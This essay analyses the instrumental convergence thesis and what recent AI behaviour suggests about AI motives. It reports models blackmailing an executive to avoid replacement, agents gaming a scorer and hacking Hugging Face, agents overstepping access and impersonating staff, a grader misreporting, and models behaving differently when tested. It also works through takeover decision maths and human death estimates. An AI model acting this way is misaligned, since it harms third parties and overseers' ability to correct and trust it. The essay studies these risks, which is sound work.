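This is less damaging to instrumental convergence than it first appears, because it leaves out most of what Bostrom was talking about. People want power stations for what they can do with them later, and someone who makes only one choice has no later choices in which to use them. When Gallow turns to choices that lead to further choices, he does find some biases.

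One is towards keeping choices open, as in the example of the doors. If Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one, she may do better to wait. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she will turn down the first one nine times in ten, because her favourite is still to come.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between a and b, or change them in a way that makes her choose a. She compares the one outcome of changing her desires with the better of the two outcomes of keeping them. If her desires for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her present desires two times out of three.

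The third, less intuitive bias is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The value of an action with a guaranteed result is a single draw from that distribution. The value of a coin toss between two results is the average of two draws, which tends to be closer to the middle. When Sia has three or more options, her favourite usually has an extreme value, so she chooses actions with guaranteed results more often. In one of Gallow's illustrations, her probabilities of choosing each of three actions are about 38%, 33% and 29%, in order from the action that leaves the least to chance to the one that leaves the most.

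He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. In his survival example, a version of Russian roulette, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round that kills her with probability 1/6 and otherwise gives her the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random Sia will probably play. Preferring to have more choices later can therefore be a reason to risk death.

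It also isn't obvious that eliminating humanity would leave Sia with more choices, because other people force decisions on us all the time. It might not leave less to chance either, since the plan might depend on how humanity reacted. Even if Sia were biased towards eliminating humanity, that bias alone would not make the outcome probable. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

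Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. His results may support a slightly more favourable conclusion. The Russian roulette example works because the safe option also ends the game, whereas in ordinary life only dying does. An AI that has nine attractive futures if it survives and one if it doesn't will usually try to survive. But Gallow is right that this depends on the situation, and that nobody can work out from the definition of rationality which situations an AI will face.

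### When more power is predictably better

Tarsney examines how much of the thesis is true under fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. He treats its utilities as random, but assumes only that we have no reason to expect it to prefer one outcome over another, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not require its desires for different outcomes to be independent of each other.

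He defines power as the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first situation than the second. If the first extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Money, energy and computing power might sometimes extend the range in this way. Survival usually offers more lotteries than death, because a dead agent can no longer influence events, and a living one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing.

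Gallow had warned that "power is useful" is true by definition if power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his simplest results are elementary, but argues that they still matter because an agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful position would also give something up, or take a small risk, to reach it.

However, real options usually involve trade-offs, since each makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney extends the results by considering only the size and shape of the range of outcomes an agent can influence, not which particular outcomes it contains, much as Turner and colleagues do. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent would prefer.

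A small version of his proof shows why. There are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each. Which situation gives it more power?

| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
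| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We cannot say which situation an agent would choose without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

This problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for any agent of this kind, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about an AI that could plausibly take over the world than about one among many competitors, where seeking power is dangerous and can mean giving up things the agent values, as people who seek power may give up a quiet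 private life. Even near-absolute power would not tempt an AI that already expected to get almost everything it wanted, or one that would lose a great deal by trying.

So the thesis is most informative about the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about, which makes Tarsney's result more alarming than Gallow's. Tarsney points out that a fifty-fifty chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be enough to worry about. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open whether an AI that seeks power would take it from anyone else. One agent can sometimes have power without others having less. For example, if four friends order a pizza and each would happily go along with the others, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, power has to come at least partly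 at someone else's expense, and this is presumably how most people imagine life with a misaligned superintelligence.

### Keeping a goal and promoting it

Gallow found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require it. Suppose a paper clip maximiser gives up paper clips at noon and takes up poetry. It made paper clips for as long as it wanted them, so it never failed to take the means to its ends. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim only that giving one up is not a failure of instrumental rationality.

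The obvious reply is Häggström's goal integrity, which predicts that the maximiser would refuse to switch. It doesn't matter much whether we would call the AI irrational for switching. A LessWrong commenter on the paper suspected that the dispute was about words, and said that the AI systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder.

The timing problem does show that we cannot deduce from an AI's intelligence alone that it will preserve its goals. Whether it will depends on how it makes decisions, in particular whether it judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Gallow's Sia does, which is why she tends to keep her desires. We have to find out by experiment whether trained systems work like that.

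Sharadin raises a related doubt in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about, so how much it promotes the goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Say a robot has a 99% chance of delivering your milk if it goes to the shop, and 99.5% if it buys the dairy first. Buying the dairy promotes the goal enormously compared with doing nothing, but hardly at all compared with going to the shop. On the other account Sharadin considers, promotion depends on whether an action is a good fit for the goal. He argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

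This objection works better against Bostrom's wording than against the formal models. Tarsney's agent compares all available plans and picks the one with the highest expected utility, so it needs no separate notion of promotion. For such an agent, the extra half a percentage point might be enough to favour the dairy, unless the dairy meant giving up something else it cared about.

### Some power, or power at any cost

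Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne used instrumental convergence in *AI Survival Stories* to argue that alignment might fail. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc of Arb Research replied that they needed a much stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis, which implies only that many agents will seek some power. Svarc calls the stronger claim Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

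Svarc compares this with being a father. A father with no power could not look after his children, so he has a reason to want some, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interests. He might also care about other people, or about fair procedures. Cappelen and his co-authors had suggested that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc answers that such agents also tend to have more varied goals, and that an AI's goals could include avoiding violent conflict or deferring to people.

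The distinction correctly identifies what the theorems are missing. But a variety of goals is reassuring only if one of them protects people strongly enough to hold up when it conflicts with the others. The AI in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can care about humans and still strip their region of resources.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to Svarc's general point. They say they meant only to argue that alignment was less likely to succeed, not to prove that it would fail. They also suggest that the argument becomes stronger if we assume more about the conditions in which AI systems will operate. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have much less to lose by turning on its owners.

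They split the resulting risk into three questions: how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Multiplying made-up answers of 50%, 30% and 30% gives a 4.5% risk from this route. This is one of several reasons they give for doubting that alignment will succeed, so they need it to lower the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

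Their reply strengthens the motive but makes it less universal. In their account, an AI seeks power at our expense because of what people do to it, so people could do something about it. But the conditions they call hostile are close to how companies already plan to manage AI, which is to replace each model with a better one and shut down any that misbehaves.

### Bounded goals and risk aversion

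The argument also depends on how much an AI has to gain from seeking power. Gallow points out that if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Thorstad mentions that an AI would be less willing to sacrifice people for gains elsewhere if it were risk-averse or had bounded utilities, meaning that no amount of success is worth more than a fixed limit.

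Suppose an AI has one unit of resources if it leaves people alone. A successful takeover would give it 100 units, and a failed one would leave it with none. It prefers to attempt a takeover if the probability of success p satisfies

p × u(100) > s × u(1)

where u(x) is the value it places on x units and s is the chance that people will let it keep the unit it has. The table gives the lowest probability of success at which it would try, for four kinds of AI and two values of s.

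| How the AI values x units | People will certainly leave it alone (s = 1) | People will switch it off nine times in ten (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to x | 1% | 0.1% |
| With diminishing returns, √x | 10% | 1% |
| With an upper limit, x/(1 + x) | about 50% | about 5% |
| One unit is enough and more is worthless | never | 10% |

An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would attempt a takeover that had only a 2% chance of working. If each extra unit is worth less to the AI than the last, which is how economists usually model risk aversion, the minimum chance of success it would accept is ten times higher. If it wants only one unit and is sure to keep it, it has no reason to attempt a takeover. These large differences don't depend on the AI caring about people.

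Such an AI is still not completely safe, because it may want a great deal of certainty about achieving a modest goal. A robot that only wants to be sure the milk arrives could raise its chances from 99% to 99.9% by taking control of the roads, and it would do so if taking control were easy enough. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power applies here too, since risk aversion mainly restrains an AI that might fail to take control.

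As a simple fix, Thorstad proposes that the AI estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic and multiply the act's value by that probability. This might not be enough, because an act worth 100 times as much as the alternative would still win with a probability of only 5% (100 × 0.05 = 5). Squaring the probability, as he also suggests, would reduce the value to 0.25, and refusing every act whose probability falls below some threshold would be stricter still. All these fixes depend on getting the rule into the AI and on the AI making honest estimates.

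The right-hand column of the table shows why Cappelen and his co-authors' reply matters. An AI that wants one unit and no more will never rebel if it feels secure, but if it expects a 90% chance of being switched off, it will attempt any rebellion with more than a 10% chance of working. Risk aversion can add to the motive in that case, because a cautious AI may see power as insurance against what people might do. Developers could remove this motive by promising never to switch the AI off, but they would give up one of their main protections against an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

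## What the behaviour of today's AI systems shows about motives

An AI that expects people to switch it off may have a reason to act against them, even if its goals are modest. Since 2025, researchers have used staged scenarios to test whether language models act on that reason. In 2026, AI agents also caused trouble outside the laboratory, often during tests that spilled onto the internet.

Bad behaviour alone reveals little about motive, because it can come from hostility, pursuit of an assigned task, role-play or error. A hostile system would go on hurting people even when it gained nothing by it. If a system is pursuing an assigned task, changing the task should change the behaviour. If it is role-playing, the behaviour should depend on cues that it is in a story. An error will often disappear when the model tries again. These explanations can overlap, since an agent may be doing its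 assigned task and also be indifferent to the people it harms.

### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated jobs at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handled a company's email and had a goal such as promoting American industry. It learned from the inbox that an executive planned to replace it at five that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Without being told to, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

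Anthropic then varied the scenario. When the models faced no replacement and their goals did not conflict with the company's, they almost never resorted to blackmail. Telling them not to harm people made blackmail rarer but did not stop it. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room, and many of the models cancelled the emergency alert that would have saved him.

Hostility is a poor explanation, because the models mostly left the executive alone when they had nothing to gain from harming him. The results look more like the self-preservation that Bostrom predicted. But in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, doubt that scenarios like this reveal much about what a model is inclined to do. They point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that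 the story closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model that follows such a script may be like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is no evidence that he is violent himself.

In another version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If it had only been acting out a thriller, it should have resorted to blackmail at least as often when it thought the scenario was fictional. This isn't a clean experiment, because the model sorted the runs itself, but the result is evidence against the view that models misbehave only because they know that nothing is at stake.

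The experiment shows that several models could come up with blackmail without being told to, and would resort to it under heavy pressure. Anthropic reported no cases of blackmail from real use, and the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone.

### The chimpanzee problem

Summerfield and colleagues criticise the whole field of research on scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees almost as their own children collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising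 it, and that many of Nim's longer "sentences" were repeated demands for food.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes its results in language that assumes the models have intentions. In one well-known study, researchers told models to do badly on a test, observed that they did, and warned developers about models that hide their abilities. The simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions. Another study counted attempts to cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating, but the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

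They make the same point about reports of models resisting shutdown. In some of these tests, the experimenters told a model both to finish its problems and to shut itself down, and the model sometimes carried on. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another was better, might waver between the two. The structure would be the same, but nobody would call the wavering a threat to humanity.

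These are good reasons to discount many individual results, but they do not show that models lack dangerous inclinations. Summerfield and colleagues say they take the risk seriously. Some of their criticism also applies less well to 2026, when agents that had not been given a villain's role broke into real companies.

### A model trained on bad code

The result that most resembles hostility comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding exercises whose answers contained security holes that the assistant did not mention. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

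This result is more informative because the experiment included control conditions like those that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the extra training used secure code, or insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which apparently depended on the code implying that the assistant would quietly harm the person it was helping.

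Here the model gained nothing from its hostile remarks, so assigned tasks and instrumental goals don't explain them. But it only made remarks, and most of its answers were still normal. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Researchers at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that they had found patterns inside such a model that were linked to villainous characters in its training text. They also reported that a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change.

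A system that never went through natural selection can therefore produce something like malice, because its training text contains a great deal of it. This weakens the argument from evolution that Pinker, LeCun and Zador make. It is also a problem for anyone who expects only indifference from an AI. But the experimenters produced this hostility, and others removed it, with little effort, which is hard to reconcile with a deep and settled wish to harm people.

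### Characters learned from human text

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases a general view of AI motives on findings like these. He rejects both the view that models will simply do as they are told and the view that training will inevitably produce a drive for power. He thinks people who hold the second view mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

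In his account, a model first learns a wide range of humanlike characters from human-written text, and later training mostly selects among them rather than giving the model a new goal. This could lead to catastrophe in several ways. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humans deserve extinction because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must eliminate the other players to win. It could also seek power because it had picked up a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the thought of being an evil mastermind.

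Amodei's best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help the researchers understand their training environments. Cheating no longer implied anything bad about Claude's character, and the wider misbehaviour went away. If Claude had been pursuing a fixed goal, changing the instruction should not have made so much difference.

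Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that a capable enough agent of good character would still notice how useful power is. Amodei can answer, much as Gallow did about becoming a billionaire, that an agent can notice an incentive without acting on it. Neither side has shown how strong the incentive would be for a system much more capable than people, and an agent with a pleasant character might be less able to resist a large temptation than a small one.

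Amodei also responds to the charge that experiments on misalignment entrap the model, saying that real training may contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. This argument is persuasive for the cheating experiment, which used the environments in which Anthropic trains its actual products. It does little to defend *Agentic Misalignment*, because that study set out to show how finished models might behave in offices, and so it matters a good deal whether the simulated office is realistic.

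### How much of a model's failure is random

Amodei expects some of the strange behaviour to be focused and persistent, and he thinks models become more coherent over long periods as they get more capable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), several of them working with Anthropic, tried to measure this coherence, asking whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time.

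They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the variance as a share of the total error:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

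A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and choosing the wrong one counts as an error of 2. A model that always chooses wrongly has a bias² of 2 and no variance, so it scores 0. A model that chooses wrongly one time in ten has a total error of 0.2, of which 0.02 is bias² and 0.18 is variance, so it scores 0.9. The second model is much better but counts as more "incoherent", because the score depends only on the pattern of a model's failures, not on how often it fails.

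Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their failures became. Difficulty was part of the reason, since hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, failures were still considerably more random in the long attempts than in the short ones, although accuracy was about the same. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. One would expect more consistent responses from a system with a firm wish to survive.

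Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

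Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be better for humanity, but their tests had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had not rewarded anything very different from those answers. They say that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. They also found that averaging several answers, up to 32 in their tests, reduced random error, though an agent acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

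### What OpenAI's agents were after

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was too sustained to be random. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and 700 took part in the attack.

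The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated answers. Nothing in this suggests that they were hostile to Hugging Face, which apparently mattered to them only because it might have information about the scoring.

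The agents were pursuing a high score and giving too little weight to the people whose systems they broke into. Stuart Russell gave a similar explanation at a summit in India in November, where he said the incident happened because OpenAI had asked the agents to do well in an exam, as Hindustan Times reports in *‘Significant loss of control’*. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi had already described another behaviour of OpenAI's models, getting round restrictions to finish a task, as an early form of instrumental convergence. OpenAI asked the agents to solve hacking exercises, but they worked on making the scorer accept cheating, so LeCun's remark that they did exactly what people had asked is only half right.

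Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that earlier training may have taught the agents this behaviour. If a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, the agent still gets the reward, which makes it more likely to cheat again. If he is right, the agents learned to pursue high scores rather than the skills their developers wanted them to learn, much like the video-game agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody has yet confirmed this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

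Noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what it did, let alone why.

### Agents that asked whether it was ethical

OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one from June in which a research agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in the agent's written reasoning, but it went ahead anyway. In another case, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and considered whether it had permission to use the money. It decided the funds were "effectively abandoned" and spent some to complete its task.

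Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether written reasoning like this reflects what actually produces a model's behaviour. These passages may show that the model gave some weight to other people's interests, since a system that gave them none would have no obvious reason to raise the question. Or the model may have learned that people write a few worried sentences before they do something dubious. In either case, the agent went ahead despite the concerns it had written down, and an AI that reliably put its task ahead of its ethics would be dangerous in much the same way as an indifferent one.

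Other cases fit different explanations. Hindustan Times lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. This looks like mistaken identity combined with a testing error, since the model was not supposed to be connected to the internet. In another, an internal research model compromised accounts unrelated to its exercise before backing off.

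In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it had begun unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency (use computing power to earn digital money). This resembles acquiring resources, which is on Bostrom's list. It would be stronger evidence for his thesis if anyone had shown that the agent was trying to earn money for some further purpose.

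The case that sounds most malicious is a false murder tip that Anthropic's agents sent to police in Philadelphia. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with a federal form that its agents had submitted against instructions, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). A false tip could seriously harm an innocent person. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the tip among similar incidents, but attributes agents' misbehaviour to excessive permissions, faulty infrastructure and training that rewards cheating, rather than to malice. Calling the tip hostile would require some evidence that the agent wanted someone to suffer from it.

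The UK AI Security Institute studied whether models would trick people to get a particular result. In August it recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tricking someone for this purpose uses them as a means, which a model can do without disliking them. Because deception takes some grasp of what people believe and how they will react, these actions were not failures of competence.

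In October a company called Trajectory Labs ran an experiment like the contrived scenarios that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, but with a real website. It instructed roughly 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the agents probed the site of Epoch AI, the research group that runs the mathematics test, and posed as members of its staff. Over three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had prepared and 487 messages to Epoch's employees. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Much of the blame belongs to whoever wrote "never give up", but people often write such instructions, and a human assistant would have understood that they don't permit impersonation.

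In a stranger case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent lost the record of what it had been doing and then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but thinks the behaviour might have come from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that outsiders plant in text. If so, an attempt to make the model safer produced something that looked like spying, and anyone who saw only the scripts would probably have inferred a sinister plan.

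The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Reports can increase because more people use agents or journalists pay more attention, so the count does not show that the models' motives are getting worse.

### Good behaviour and successful correction

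A list of incidents leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. Roughly 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face, and at least one refused outright, calling the activity malicious. In a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it. The refusal shows that the pressure to get a good score did not affect every agent in the same way. However, there were too few refusals to prevent the attack, which makes them less reassuring.

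Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found none of them "egregiously misaligned" and was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control, although every model did something concerning in simulated settings. Those models were less capable than the ones involved in the 2026 incidents. But even Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning, called the risk from September 2026 models low.

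Developers have also corrected several specific problems. The change to Claude's instructions stopped cheating from spreading into general bad behaviour, and a little retraining reversed the effects of insecure code. OpenAI says that since its incidents it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved how it grades alignment and extended its monitoring. Blocking the internet removes some opportunities to misbehave but doesn't change how a model would act if it had them. Better grading might change the model if the grader is sound. The most recent incident on OpenAI's list in mid-October involved an AI grader that tried to submit fraudulent reports on its own findings.

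Amodei set a more ambitious goal for 2026 of training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. He thinks training a whole character generalises better than training it to follow a list of rules. He may be right, since the experiment with insecure code suggests that bad character generalises widely, and good character might too. The false murder tip suggests that Anthropic was still some way from meeting that goal.

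### From present models to a superintelligence

These findings are evidence about a superintelligence only to the extent that it would resemble today's models. If developers build it with similar methods, it may well begin with a similar mixture of learned characters and tendency to pursue high scores. It is harder to infer what it would do with much greater abilities.

Testing becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release checks. When researchers altered a model's internals to make it believe it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse. Contrived scenarios may exaggerate a model's bad tendencies, but a model that recognises the test may hide them, and researchers can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

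A more capable AI would also have more options. Amodei imagines 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, working at ten times human speed. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objects that Amodei is still considering only modest gains in ability. An agent that takes hospital data without a government's permission, because its task seems more important, does limited damage. A system with the same priorities that could outmanoeuvre every government would be much more dangerous, and the smaller case doesn't show that it would refuse to cause greater harm. METR wants investigators to examine whether agents would have been willing to do worse under different circumstances, but nobody seems to know whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been.

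The work of Hägele and colleagues offers some hope that such a system would be too inconsistent to carry out a long plan against humanity, but not in cases where training rewards the wrong thing. If Bengio is right about how OpenAI's agents learned to cheat, the attack on Hugging Face was one of those cases.

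## Whether an AI that had taken control would let people live

Suppose a superintelligence has carried out a long plan against humanity and now runs the armies, factories and power stations, and nobody can switch it off. Most people could still be alive at that point. Their survival would then depend on whether the AI had any reason to spare them, and people who agree that a takeover would be a disaster disagree widely about whether it would have one.

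### What it would cost to spare people

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, and lose almost none of the energy.

Keeping people alive would probably set the AI back mainly by delaying it. If it expanded its industry as fast as possible, it might boil the oceans, so it would have to slow down or move people into shelters first. During the delay, some distant galaxies would drift permanently out of its reach. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth survivable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt came to a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the AI would probably lose well under a billionth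 of the resources it would eventually control. If it kept people only as digital copies of their brains, it might lose a trillionth.

If sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, a very slight concern for them could be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He doesn't know of any plausible account of an AI's psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care even slightly about the civilisation that created it.

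Soares also argued that an AI might kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence. Christiano thinks this matters for a fairly weak AI, which might find killing people the easiest way to win, but that a very powerful one could make itself safe from them using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that it would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent police officers to every human being.

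The AI might also spare people because somebody else wanted it to. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that kept control of its AI might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether its own victory was real might use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, in case it was in such a simulation. Soares says that one family of arguments like this has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely. The arguments are far-fetched, but they wouldn't have to be very convincing to justify using such a small share of the AI's resources.

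### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt describes three ways in which an AI could care slightly about people and still let them die. It might be impatient, so that a month's delay mattered far more to it than losing a billionth of its resources. Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources they were competing for. Or the AI might intend to protect people but never do it, just as someone can sincerely mean to write to an old teacher and not do so for thirty years. Organisations are even worse than individuals at small, easy tasks unrelated to the rest of their work.

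It is also unclear how much concern for people counts as "slight". One reader of the notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and whatever it can do with a star as a gain of 1,000. It would consider killing 8 billion people as bad as losing 8 million stars, which seems like a good deal of concern. If it could eventually reach a billion billion stars (an invented figure), though, a billionth of them would be a billion stars, and it would rather have those than save us. If each extra star mattered less to it than the one before, it would be willing to wait a month to save us.

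### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people, averaged over the ways it could go. He puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. His figures for each cause are below.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
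| The AI wants to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

Extinction contributes 25 percentage points to the total for deaths. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.

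The second row comes closest to hostility, and it accounts for only about a sixth of the extinction risk. Greenblatt thinks an AI could acquire specific preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in its training, or could harm people to carry out a threat against somebody else. He considers both unlikely. The risk in the third row depends on how strong the AI is. An AI that could barely win might need to start a pandemic to take control, while one that needed human allies for a time would have a reason to kill fewer people.

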